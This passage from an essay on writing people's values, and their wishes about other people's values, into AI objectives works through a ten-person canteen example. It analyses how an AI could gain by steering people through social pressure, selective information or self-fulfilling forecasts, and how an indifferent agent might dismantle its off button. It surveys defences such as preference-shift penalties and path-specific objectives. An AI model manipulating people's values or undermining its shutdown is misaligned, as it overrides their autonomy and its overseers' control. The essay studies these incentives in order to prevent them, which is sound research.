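| 0.69 | 0.126 | 0.0189 | 0.21 |
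| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 (her present value) | 0.17 | 0.031 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.063 | 0.3 |

Minimising expected distance gives the median, 0.6. Minimising expected squared distance gives the mean, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. A designer who wants to minimise the largest possible distance would ignore the probabilities and choose the midpoint, 0.75.

Neither process of reflection ends at 0.69 or 0.75. This may be harmless if the number only sets how much to spend on better conditions for hens, but it is worse if the endpoints stand for different moral views. If one process convinces Ana that killing animals is wrong and the other convinces her that only their suffering matters, she may reject a position between the two after either process.

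The median avoids compromises but can change abruptly. If the probability of 0.6 falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the median jumps from 0.6 to 0.9, while the mean moves only from 0.747 to 0.753. An AI that follows the median could therefore reverse its plans because of a tiny change in its evidence.

Some conclusions don't depend on the measure. Any target below 0.6 is further from both endpoints than 0.6 is, and any target above 0.9 is further from both than 0.9 is. Carlsmith makes a similar point about his own possible selves. They may disagree about a lot, but almost all of them would reject a life spent eating as many bricks as possible. An AI could act with some confidence on whatever all the plausible endpoints share and be more careful about the rest.

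The probabilities may reflect the AI's uncertainty about a single endpoint of Ana's reflection, in which case better modelling will help. But the endpoint might depend on the order of events, so that she reaches 0.6 if she talks to farmers first and 0.9 if she talks to activists first. There is then no single endpoint to identify, and whoever arranges the meetings decides which one she reaches. As with a target that follows Ana's values, an AI whose job was to bring the nine others to her reflective values would have reason to steer her. Left alone, the nine would end up an average of 0.267 from 0.6 and 0.433 from 0.9, so the AI would send her to the farmers first. A designer could remove this incentive by letting Ana, or someone with no stake in the result, choose the order.

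### Acting before the reflection is over

An AI usually has to act before anyone knows what Ana would value after reflection. It can commit to its best estimate now, act on the estimate but keep revising it, or follow her present values while helping her reflect.

Suppose the AI does Ana's shopping for ten years and decides each year how much weight to give to animals. After three years the endpoint becomes clear, either because the AI's model of Ana has improved or because she has reached the endpoint herself. The table adds up the expected yearly distances.

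| Policy | Distance from her reflective value over ten years | Distance from her present value in the first three years |
|---|---|---|
| Fix 0.6 now | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Use 0.6, then switch to the endpoint | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Use 0.8 while she reflects, then switch | 0.51 | 0 |

Keeping the estimate open is best by Ana's reflective values. For the first three years, however, she would see the AI buy food she disapproves of, based on a prediction about what she will think later. Yudkowsky holds that people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. He exempts a powerful AI from this rule because following a fatal wish to the letter would not be kind, but that reason hardly applies to buying groceries.

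Waiting loses 0.17 a year, so it loses more than fixing the estimate at 0.6 if reflection takes longer than about 5.3 years, and Ana may never finish. Fixing an estimate prevents anyone from manipulating the AI's objective later, but it also makes any error permanent. Keeping the estimate open loses its advantage too if the AI's early action is irreversible, such as signing a ten-year contract with a supplier. Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open wherever it can't predict what people will decide, and this seems right for irreversible decisions even if it means some loss.

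Helping Ana reflect has a further benefit if Carlsmith is right that she partly creates the answer by choosing it, but the help works only if she does the thinking. Yudkowsky worries that people who could consult their extrapolated volitions would stop developing their own philosophies, until the only method left to extrapolate was asking the AI. So an AI that tells Ana she would end at 0.6 may spoil the reflection it was predicting. It could instead give her information, introduce her to people who disagree with her, and share its forecast only if she asked.

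How much of this Ana should want depends on how settled her values are. Lukas Gloor, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, argues that reflection offers the most to people who are unsure of their values. Someone with firm convictions also has something to lose, because a poorly understood process may lead her away from a cause she thinks is worth fighting for. If Ana is at 0.8 only because she has never thought much about animals, she risks little by letting the AI act on an estimate. If she reached 0.8 after working with animals for twenty years, the AI should have much stronger evidence before it acts on 0.6.

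## Writing a wish that society share one's values into an objective, for one person and for many

Ana, who is at 0.8, may want not only to reflect on her own values but also for the other nine people to be at 0.8. An AI that serves this wish has to treat other people's values as something to optimise. If all ten people have such wishes, the AI also has to combine them, and the most obvious way to do so gives it a reason to convert the minority.

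### Serving one person's wish

Let xⱼ be the value that person j holds and t the target. The simplest objective for Ana is to minimise

D = (1/9) Σ |xⱼ − t|,

summed over the nine others. With t = 0.8 and everyone at their present positions, D = 0.4. The target could be Ana's present value, whatever she comes to value, or what she would value on reflection. But the designer also has to choose how to measure distance, because this affects whom the AI tries to persuade.

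Suppose the AI can produce a total movement of 0.6 among the six people at 0.2. It could move one of them to 0.8 or each of them by 0.1. Either way, the sum of distances falls from 3.6 to 3.0, so both options are equally good under the objective above. If large disagreements bother Ana disproportionately, squared distances represent her wish better. Their sum falls from 2.16 to 1.8 if the AI moves one person to 0.8, but to 1.5 if it moves all six by 0.1. If she counts only people who fully agree with her, the small shifts don't help, and the AI should concentrate on whoever is easiest to convert.

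None of these measures accounts for how the AI changes people's views. Suppose honest argument would move each of the six by 0.1, showing them only facts that favour Ana's view would move them by 0.3, and social pressure would move them by 0.6. D would fall to 0.333 with argument, 0.2 with selective information and 0 with pressure, so the AI would choose pressure. A penalty of 0.15 for using pressure would not change its choice, and one of 0.25 would only make it switch to selective information. A designer who wants the AI to use only argument could forbid the other methods, but would have to define where argument ends and selective information begins, since every argument selects some facts.

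Telling the AI that outward conformity doesn't count is not enough, because pressure on behaviour can eventually change values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of polygamy among Mormons. Their church endorsed it until the US government put intense pressure on Mormons to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. An AI could likewise make people conform and wait for their values to change.

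### Delegating persuasion to an AI

Ana is free to argue with her neighbours, lend them books and tell them what she thinks of their dinner. So it may seem acceptable for an AI to do these things for her, since each conversation would be acceptable if she had it herself, and people already pay campaigners to reach audiences they could not reach alone.

But Ana's own efforts are acceptable partly because they are limited. She has a few hours a week, and so do the people who disagree with her. Her neighbours know who is talking to them and why, and they may change her mind. An AI could talk to thousands of people at once and adapt its approach to each, without any chance of their changing Ana's mind. (How persuasive AI systems are in practice is a question for a later section.)

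Even if every message is honest, their total effect could still be worrying. According to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), a British committee's 1979 report on obscenity law held that no one knows in advance which social and moral developments will prove desirable, and that how a society develops is part of what makes it good. On this view, people should work out new ideals consciously, by exchanging views. There would be much less exchange if one person's AI did most of the talking.

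These considerations allow some delegation. An AI that helps Ana write a better letter to her neighbours leaves most of the limits in place. One that contacts the neighbours itself removes several of those limits, so a designer might cap how many people it approaches and require it to tell them whose wish it is serving.

### Adding up ten people's wishes

Now suppose that each of the ten people wants the other nine to share his or her present values, and that one AI serves them all. For each person, take the mean distance between the others' values and that person's own, then add up the ten results. If nobody's values change, each of the six is 0.6 away from four people, for a mean of 0.267 across the other nine, and each of the four is 0.6 away from six people, for a mean of 0.4. The total is 6 × 0.267 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.2.

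The table compares this with moving everyone to a single point. Lower is better.

| Outcome | Mean distances, by present values | The same, with weight 0.5 on keeping one's own values | Mean squared distances, by present values | Mean distances, by final values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays put | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.92 | 3.2 |
| Everyone at 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Everyone at 0.44 | 2.88 | 4.32 | 0.864 | 0 |
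| Everyone at 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 2.16 | 0 |

In the first column of numbers, the AI does best by converting the four to 0.2. Each conversion pleases the six, which lowers the total by 0.4, and displeases the other three members of the minority, which raises it by 0.2. The AI gains 0.2 from every conversion, so it has no reason to stop until it has converted all four.

This calculation leaves out people's wishes to keep their own values. Suppose the AI adds k times the distance that each person has moved. Converting all four then scores 2.4 + 2.4k, which is worse than 3.2 once k exceeds one third. For a majority of M people at one point and a minority of m at another, the AI leaves the minority alone if

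k > (M − m + 1) / (M + m − 1).

With five people on each side, k only has to exceed 1/9. To protect one dissenter among ten people, it has to exceed 1.

The threshold never rises above 1, because each person's wish about the others is an average, which has the same total weight however many others there are. If the AI added up the distances instead, the threshold would be M − m + 1. A lone dissenter in a population of a million would be safe only if her wish to keep her values counted 999,999 times as much as any one person's wish to change them. The choice between averaging and adding therefore decides whether a large enough majority can always get its way.

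With squared distances, the best common point is the mean, 0.44, which nobody currently holds. Squaring also means no finite k stops the AI from steering people, because the first small step away from a person's values adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the AI can move each person separately and k is 1, it moves the six to 0.333 and the four to 0.6.

If the AI scores the result by the values people end up with, any society whose members all share the same values gets a perfect score. Adding a weight on keeping one's own values doesn't prevent this, because anyone whose values were changed now holds the new values as their own. The AI would choose whichever set of values was easiest to bring everyone to, even one that all ten people would reject today.

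### Whether these wishes should count

An AI can avoid these results by leaving such wishes out of the total. Philosophers and economists have debated at length whether such wishes should count, mainly as a problem for utilitarianism, which judges policies by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences taken together. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) starts from a case by Bernard Williams in which most citizens are so prejudiced against a small minority that merely knowing it is there disturbs them. If their discomfort counts, the total may favour removing the minority.

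The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, because no real Nazi's desires were strong enough to outweigh the suffering they caused. Chang answers that the desires don't need to be unusually strong, because at any given strength they will outweigh the victims' suffering if there are enough persecutors per victim. He concludes that discounting such preferences is not enough and that a liberal theory has to exclude them. His conclusion holds for totals like the one with the threshold of 999,999, but not if the AI averages each person's wishes about others, since any k above 1 then protects every minority. However, a designer who used averages would have to explain why a wish about one neighbour should count for less in a larger society.

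Dworkin proposed excluding what he called external preferences. A white applicant may want a law school to stay segregated because this improves his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only the first. He argued that counting the second is a form of double counting, because the outcome then depends on what people think of each other as well as what they want for themselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is undercounting, since it ignores part of what some people want. Chang thinks the charge of double counting persuades only those who have already decided that external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

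Dworkin illustrates the argument with the example of Sarah. A constitution that counted Sarah's preferences twice would be unacceptable. But if a constitution counts everyone equally, and also counts the wish of the many people who love Sarah that her preferences count twice, she gets much more than she otherwise would, which undermines the equal treatment. A utilitarian can reply that only the admirers' disappointment counts, and that their opinion needn't be true. Dworkin thinks this reply is inadequate because utilitarianism rests on the claim that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight. Officials who believe that claim should regard a Nazi's theory of justice as false and try to defeat it, so they can't also try to satisfy the Nazi's wish that Jews get less.

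Chang doubts this is a contradiction. A utilitarian could try to talk people out of a rival theory while still counting their disappointment for as long as they believed it. But the utilitarian's policies would then depend partly on how popular false theories were, and would sometimes sacrifice people's own interests to satisfy preferences based on those theories. This seems a strong reason not to count such preferences, even if counting them is consistent. The reason is stronger still for an AI that can change which theories are popular.

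The distinction is hard to apply because people's motives are mixed. Someone may object to meat in the canteen both because she dislikes the smell and because she thinks eating it is wrong, and she may not know how much each reason matters to her. Dworkin, discussing objections to pornography, considers treating every mixed preference as tainted but prefers a rule that lets such preferences justify only minor burdens. That rule would probably allow a separate counter for meat but not a ban. An AI that rewrote the values of the six would presumably impose a serious burden on them, so mixed preferences could not justify it.

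### What a filter would throw away

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences". An "input filter" removes certain preferences before anyone adds up the rest. Goodin thinks the decision to add up people's preferences itself restricts which ones can count, and that the filter therefore does not need a separate moral theory.

Filters differ in how much they remove. As Chang reports, the economist John Harsanyi excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our obligations to other people come from general goodwill, and goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count. Harsanyi at first counted kind preferences about others, such as a wish for one's friends to do well, but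 he later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

Armstrong has likewise suggested removing anti-altruistic preferences before combining different people's utility functions. He says there are strong game-theoretic reasons for this. One is probably that if an AI compensates people for giving up hostile wishes, they benefit from having such wishes.

A filter for malice would not protect the four people at 0.8. The six may think, out of kindness, that the four make themselves miserable over animals and would be happier at 0.2. All ten wishes would pass the filter, and converting the minority would still score best. To prevent this, a designer has to exclude convergence preferences whatever their motive, or give people's wishes to keep their own values enough weight.

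Excluding all external preferences has a drawback too. An abolitionist who had never been enslaved but wanted slave owners to see that slavery was wrong had an external preference. Dworkin's rule would discard it along with the slave owners' wish that everyone accept slavery. Chang points out that the reasoning behind the rule applies to every moral theory other than utilitarianism, including egalitarian ones such as John Rawls's.

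One reply is that the objective doesn't need the abolitionist's wish, because the enslaved people's own wish to be free is personal and counts in full. This works only if the objective includes the victims. The hens aren't among the ten people, so if the AI ignores Ana's wish on their behalf, their interests may have no weight at all. Forethought makes the related point that many groups ended their own mistreatment by protesting and organising, but chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

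A designer could solve this by giving animals' interests weight directly in the objective. That would take a position on the question that divides the ten people, but so would giving those interests no weight. Ana's wish that hens suffer less would no longer have to count as a preference of hers, because the objective would already include the hens' interests. The designer could then leave out her wish that the other nine agree with her without making the hens worse off.

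Chang cites a narrower rule from C. Edwin Baker, who would exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth, so the abolitionist's wish would still count. Eric Rakowski objects that other external preferences also cause trouble. Someone can think that heterosexuality is the only proper form of sexuality without thinking that gay people are worth less, and Baker's rule would let that person's wish count against gay people.

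Dworkin's own rule may also exclude too much, because it leaves out personal preferences that depend on moral views. Chang gives the example of environmentalists who enjoy recycling because they think it right. If their satisfaction doesn't count, a planner has reason to make them recycle less. Chang would therefore count moral beliefs to the extent that they concern how someone wants to live. His version counts Ana's wish not to eat meat and Luis's wish to care more about animals, and excludes only their wishes about how others should live.

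### Sen's paradox

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that wishes about other people can also bring two principles that most people accept into conflict. The first is that people may decide certain private matters for themselves, such as what to read. The second, the Pareto principle, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is the better outcome.

Suppose there is only one copy of a book that defends eating meat. Ana would prefer that nobody read it, but she would rather read it herself than let Ben read it, because he is easily swayed. Ben wants to read it, but he would rather Ana read it, because it might change her mind.

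| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No one reads it | Ana reads it | Ben reads it |
| Ben | Ana reads it | Ben reads it | No one reads it |

If Ana and Ben each decide what to read, Ben reads the book and Ana doesn't. But both would prefer that Ana read it instead of Ben. An AI that respects their liberty therefore leaves them with an outcome that both consider worse than an available alternative.

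Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't hold universally. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite conclusion from similar conflicts. They argued that policy should depend only on how well off people are by their own preferences, not on separate ideas of fairness. Filtering out external preferences is another way to remove the problem. This leaves only Ana's personal preference not to read the book and Ben's to read it, so they no longer agree that Ana should be the one to read it.

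Chang argues that people can keep both principles if they are free to give up their rights. Ana could agree to read the book in return for Ben's promise not to read it. More generally, he would let unanimous preferences prevail and apply principles of fairness only when people's preferences conflict. An AI that followed this rule would count wishes about others if everyone's full preferences agreed. It would still not convert the four to 0.2, because they object.

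### How such wishes can keep a society diverse

So far, each person's wish has covered all nine others equally. In reality, people often care most about their own children's values, and the effects can be very different. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier modelled a population with two traits, in which parents prefer children who share their own. A parent who makes effort d passes on the trait directly with probability d. If this fails, the child copies someone at random from the whole population. When a share q of the population has the parent's trait, the child acquires it with probability

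d + (1 − d)q.

Parents in the majority need to make less effort to pass on their trait because their children will probably pick it up anyway. If effort d lowers a parent's utility by d²/2 and V is how much the parent cares about sharing the trait, the best effort is d = V(1 − q), where q is the share of people who have the trait.

In a population divided like the ten people, 60% are at 0.2 and 40% at 0.8. With V = 1 for everyone, the majority's effort is 0.4 and the minority's is 0.6. Each group then passes on its trait with probability 0.76. The majority's share in the next generation is 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.552, and it keeps falling toward one half. If the minority cares twice as much as the majority about passing on its trait, the present majority's share falls toward a third instead. Neither trait dies out, because the rarer one becomes, the harder its holders work to pass it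 on.

An AI could upset this balance by making it easier for parents to pass on their values. If every parent had an AI tutor that passed on the family's values without fail, the shares would stay at 60% and 40%. If only the majority had one, the minority would shrink from 40% to about 30% in one generation. The model doesn't cover wishes about strangers, but it shows that the number of people who want to spread their values is a poor guide to how uniform a society will become. The result also depends on whom they want to influence and how much effort that takes.

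### Whether reflection would bring agreement

If everyone would come to agree after enough reflection, an AI could help people reflect and would have no conflict to resolve. Forethought concludes that a demanding version of this hope is unlikely even under favourable conditions. In that version, most people with power reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it.

People already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but this is weak evidence that they will agree in the future, because much of the agreement is about means. Good health is useful both to someone who values only pleasure and to someone who values only getting what she wants. As technology lets people pursue each aim further, the lives they choose may have less and less in common. People also have reason to hide or abandon unusual views, since expressing them makes it harder to cooperate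 with others. Most people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their values have had little chance to diverge. Past moral progress is also weak evidence of future agreement, since people judge it by the values that history has given them.

The essay's main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral truths, reflection may lead people to the same beliefs, but the truth may be so strange that they don't act on it or would rather not learn it. If there are none, people start from different values and different ideas about how to reflect, so nothing ensures that they will end up with the same values. Even two people who came to value only pleasure might disagree about which experiences were best. On the simplest view without independent moral truths, what is better is just what a person now prefers, and agreement with everyone is impossible. The ten people illustrate this, since no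 single point is at distance zero from both 0.2 and 0.8.

Very capable AI advisers would correct many factual errors, but people might not want advice that challenges their values. Forethought notes that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Ben, for example, may not care that he would be at 0.6 after a million years of thought.

This pessimism depends partly on how much agreement is necessary. Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, so small differences could make the outcome much worse. The ten people need much less agreement. If reflection brought them all to between 0.55 and 0.65, they could easily settle on a canteen rule. The argument is more serious for coherent extrapolated volition, because it acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

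### Trading instead of converting

People who will never agree may still be able to make deals, which the philosopher Toby Ord discussed in a 2015 article on moral trade. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering. Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

The ten people could do the same. Suppose someone proposes that the canteen buy only from farms with good conditions for hens. Each of the four would gain 10 points from this rule and each of the six would lose 2, so the six would vote it down. But if the four offered to take over the cleaning rota in return, each of them would lose 3 points and each of the six would gain 4. With both changes, each of the four would gain 7 points overall and each of the six would gain 2. Everyone gains by their own standards, so no one has to compare one person's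 points with another's or change their values.

Such a deal helps Ana if she wants agreement for its results. If she wants it for its own sake, people would have to trade changes in their values, which Armstrong also considers possible. The four might agree to move to 0.7 if the six move to 0.3. With squared distances, this brings everyone closer on average to the people they want to agree with. With plain distances, each of the six loses slightly and would refuse, because their five allies move away by more in total than the four come closer.

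Convergence preferences are probably among the hardest to satisfy by trade. Forethought expects the largest gains from trade when people care about different things. In its example, one group wants a familiar kind of utopia and needs only our galaxy for it, while another fills all the other galaxies with as much well-being as possible. Two groups that each want everyone to share their values can't divide things up this way, because their preferences concern the same minds. Similarly, Forethought says that people who agree that worship matters but disagree about which god to worship may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

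Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal advocate paid him. Whether or not she paid, she would probably think the world worse than if he had never existed. Forethought warns that on views that give harms more weight than benefits, using a small share of resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the future's value. An AI negotiating for Ana would make her easier to exploit if it revealed how much she cared about hens, unless some rule made threats unprofitable.

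Even so, Forethought considers trade among people who still disagree a more realistic route to a very good future than widespread agreement. Such trade needs some protection for minorities, since a majority can ban things that it cares little about and the minority values highly. The terms also depend on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If the AI will convert the four to 0.2 unless there is a deal, they may take over the cleaning and give up on the hens to avoid being converted. If the AI will leave everyone's values as they are when there is no deal, the four can refuse to clean until the six accept the rule.

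## Writing a wish that values change without steering into an objective

A promise to leave people's values alone protects the four people at 0.8 when bargaining fails. Someone with a non-steering preference wants that promise to hold all the time, even when the AI could move others toward her own view. She has no target for other people's values, so an objective has to measure how far the AI has moved them, which requires a baseline.

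### Why the choice of baseline matters

The easiest baseline to measure is people's current values. The table compares this baseline with the unsteered path for the nine people other than Ana. Each figure is a mean distance after ten years, so lower is better.

| Action | Distance from present values | Distance from the unsteered path | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 0.067 | 0 | 0.067 |
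| Freeze present values | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Persuade the nine to 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.6 |
| Persuade the nine to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.733 |

The 0.067 in the first row is the unsteered drift of the six, averaged over the nine (6 × 0.1 / 9). A penalty on distance from present values counts this drift as damage, so the AI does best by locking values in, even though the penalty is meant to stop steering. A penalty on distance from the unsteered path reverses the order.

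Adding the two penalties does not settle the matter, because leaving people alone then scores the same as freezing them or stopping the six anywhere between 0.2 and 0.3. Even if the six would reach 0.7 over fifty years, freezing them at 0.2 would still score a perfect 0 on the first penalty.

### Predicting shifts in preferences and penalising them

To use the unsteered path, an AI has to predict it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this for the software that selects which posts or videos people see. Such software can gain by changing its users, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. The method has four steps:

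1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer people's changing preferences from those choices, using an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
3. Run the model forward to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender and under a baseline.
4. Penalise the new recommender during training for the difference between the two.

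The ideal baseline would be how a user's preferences would change if she could take in all the available content and fully control how they developed. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so Carroll and colleagues instead use the changes that occur under a recommender that picks items at random, which they call "natural preference shifts".

Let u be a list of numbers for a person's preferences and x a list for an item's features. The item is worth u · x to her, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The difference between the two courses is

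D = Σ E[uₜ · xₜ − nₜ · xₜ],

where xₜ is the item she chooses at step t, uₜ is her preferences under the new recommender, and nₜ is her natural preferences at that step. D is large if she enjoys what she gets much more than she would have enjoyed it without the recommender's influence.

The experiment used simulated users whose preferences were represented as angles on a circle. Their preferences began near 130°, but users with preferences near 80° or 270° chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences toward those angles. Some recommenders planned one step ahead and others further. The penalised recommenders trained on an equal mix of three scores, which rated their choices by users' actual, initial and natural preferences.

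| Recommender | By actual preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender gathered its users in one region of the circle. They were satisfied there, but the content would have scored zero or worse under their initial and natural preferences. The penalty largely fixed this, but it also lowered the score under their actual preferences from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a 30% drop is large for a company that depends on engagement.

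The totals are biased towards the penalised recommenders because they trained on the same three scores. The penalty also worked in a harder test, where designers didn't know how users change and had to rely on the learned model. The true total was 15.52 with the penalty, compared with 3.36 for a recommender that trained on the same model without one. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the worse one's total, at 7.17. These results come from a simulation that the researchers designed to reward influencing users, and the simulated users were far simpler than real people.

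The canteen example reveals a further problem. If λ is the weight on the penalty, the objective for each step becomes

u · x − λ(u · x − n · x) = (1 − λ)(u · x) + λ(n · x),

so the AI is scored partly by the values people come to have and partly by the ones they would have had. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the canteen AI sets the rule at 0.3. If it leaves everyone alone, the rule is a mean distance of 0.2 from people's values by either measure, for a score of 0.2. If it persuades the four at 0.8 to accept 0.3, the first distance falls to 0 and the score to 0.1. The AI still has a reason to persuade them, because the penalty applies to the rule it picks and not to the change in their values.

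At λ = 1 the two options tie, so the AI has no reason to prefer either. Above 1, the AI gains by making people like its choices less than they otherwise would, which nobody wants.

### Removing the reason to steer

An AI with λ = 1 ignores the values that people actually come to hold, and so does the natural shifts objective, one of the eight compared earlier. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what would be good for it and deliberate influence could easily harm it. People's values are a clear case. There may be no agreed ranking of them, and designers may not trust themselves to write one.

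The method starts with a diagram of causes. One arrow runs from the AI's action to people's values and another from those values to the AI's score. An AI can have a reason to control people's values only if such a path exists, so designers cut it in the model that calculates the score. The AI then maximises

U(a, Z₀),

where a is its action and Z₀ is the values people would have had if it had taken a default action instead. Designers can get Z₀ by simulating a default policy that they trust, by using a rule for how values tend to develop, or by holding values fixed where they are. The last is the crudest but does not cause lock-in here, because the AI has nothing to gain from keeping people at the values it assumes.

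Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With the path-specific objective, the robot calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot does take the short way, so it still responds to changes in the world that it has no reason to cause.

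The canteen AI would likewise set the rule at 0.3, the best choice by people's unsteered values, and would gain nothing from persuading anyone. But it could still change their values by accident. Suppose eating under the rule moves each person 10% of the way toward it every year. After ten years, the four people at 0.8 would be at 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.47.

A simulated recommender showed the same weakness. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Removing the recommender's incentive to change their interests slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even choosing topics at random caused some drift. The method therefore makes an AI safe only if people's values are "stable", meaning that influence the AI has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already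 face pressure from many directions, but they have no way to prove stability.

If Ana objects only to being directed toward a result, then at 0.47 the AI has respected her wish. If she objects to an AI having that much influence at all, the objective also needs a penalty on how far people's values move from the unsteered path.

### Making the AI indifferent to changes in values

Armstrong's indifferent agent addresses changes in an AI's own values. It is also relevant to changes in people's values if the AI's objective tracks those values, because changing a person's values then changes the objective. Suppose an AI serves Ana's current values, u, and expects to earn 10 points. If it would expect only 4 points after her values changed to v, it has a reason to prevent the change. If it would expect 15, it has a reason to cause the change.

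Armstrong's solution is to compensate the AI when the change happens. Its objective becomes

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change).

On average, the first two terms cancel, leaving the 10 points the AI would have earned anyway. Persuading Ana to adopt values that are easier to satisfy raises both terms equally, so the AI gains nothing by doing it.

The formula works only if "no change" is possible. Armstrong therefore sends the signal to update through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Designers can build such a process between Ana and the AI, but not inside Ana's head. This would make the AI indifferent to whether it learns of her new values, but designers would still need a model of how its behaviour affects what she values.

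Indifference also gives the AI no reason to protect what it is indifferent to. Armstrong notes that an AI indifferent to its off button might dismantle the button for parts. Similarly, an AI indifferent to whether Ana changes her mind might make it harder for her to reconsider. It would also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. For example, it would sign a ten-year contract with a meat supplier to save Ana a little money now, even if it expected her to be a vegan by next year.

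The same paper sets out a stricter condition, which Armstrong calls "conservation of expected ethics". Let C(u) mean that u is the correct account of what the AI should value. For every action a and every fact h,

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

The AI's opinion about the right values may change as it learns, but no action may change it in a direction the AI can predict. The value Ana reaches by reflection may depend on whom she meets first. If the correct value is whichever one she reaches, the AI breaks this condition by arranging her meetings. It could satisfy the condition if the correct value were the one she would reach with a coin flip deciding the order of her meetings. Armstrong doubts that anyone knows how to build such an agent in general, and thinks the condition may be too strict to be useful.

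### Planning less far ahead

Shortening the planning horizon is an unreliable safeguard. In the earlier case from Carroll and colleagues, influence was optimal only for horizons between 6 and 15 steps. The recommender experiment suggests that a shorter horizon helps when influence isn't penalised. Without a penalty, planning one step ahead was better for users' initial preferences than planning further (1.99 against −0.08), though it still pushed users in the same direction. With a penalty, planning further was better (6.21 against 3.61), because keeping people near their natural course takes foresight, as manipulating them does. A designer who penalises influence should therefore be wary of also shortening the horizon.

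Another way to stop an AI from benefiting later from changes it causes in users' preferences is to move it to a different group of users at every step. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed this idea, and Farquhar and colleagues tested it on recommenders. At first users' preferences drifted less, because the recommenders learned more slowly. But moving between groups eventually made the recommenders' predictions more accurate, and more accurate recommendations caused more drift.

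### Whether anyone can know the baseline

Every method that relies on the unsteered path needs a forecast of it, and values are hard to forecast. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) proposes a test using the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. A language model is given the answers up to some year and predicts the share of people who will give the liberal answer later. The later surveys must have come out after the model's training data ends, so that it can't have trained on the results. The test compares the model's predictions with those of simple statistical methods, such as repeating the last figure or extending the trend. The February 2026 version is a self-published draft that describes the design but reports no results, so it is not evidence that language models can forecast values.

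The draft is more useful for the difficulties it describes. In its figures, 11% of Americans in 1973 and 13% in 1990 considered same-sex relations not wrong. A straight line through those two points reaches about 17% in 2021, but the actual figure was 62%. Trends can also reverse, because social change sometimes provokes organised opposition. Ghenis cites recent declines in support for LGBTQ+ rights after years of growth. Some apparent changes in attitude may also be changes in honesty, because the survey switched from in-person interviews to mostly online questionnaires between 2020 and 2022, and people may be more candid online.

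A bad forecast does more harm under some methods than others. Suppose the AI wrongly predicts that the six will drift to 0.5 by themselves. If it is penalized for distance from that forecast, leaving them alone incurs a penalty of 6 × 0.2 / 9 = 0.133, and persuading them to move to 0.5 incurs none. The AI then has a reason to make its wrong forecast come true. Whoever controls the forecast can choose where people's values go, while the AI appears only to respect their natural course. A path-specific objective with the same forecast would pick a canteen rule for values that people don't hold, which is bad, but it would give the AI no reason to make them hold those values.

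"Without the AI's influence" also becomes ambiguous once AI is part of ordinary life, because it could mean without this AI or without any AI. Suppose two companies each run an AI that would persuade the six to move to 0.8. If either AI stopped, the other would still move them, so each AI's baseline is 0.8 and each scores 0 for influence. Yet together they have moved the nine an average of 0.333 from where they would otherwise have been. To count this influence, the companies would have to calculate a joint baseline and share the penalty, and they have little reason to do so voluntarily.

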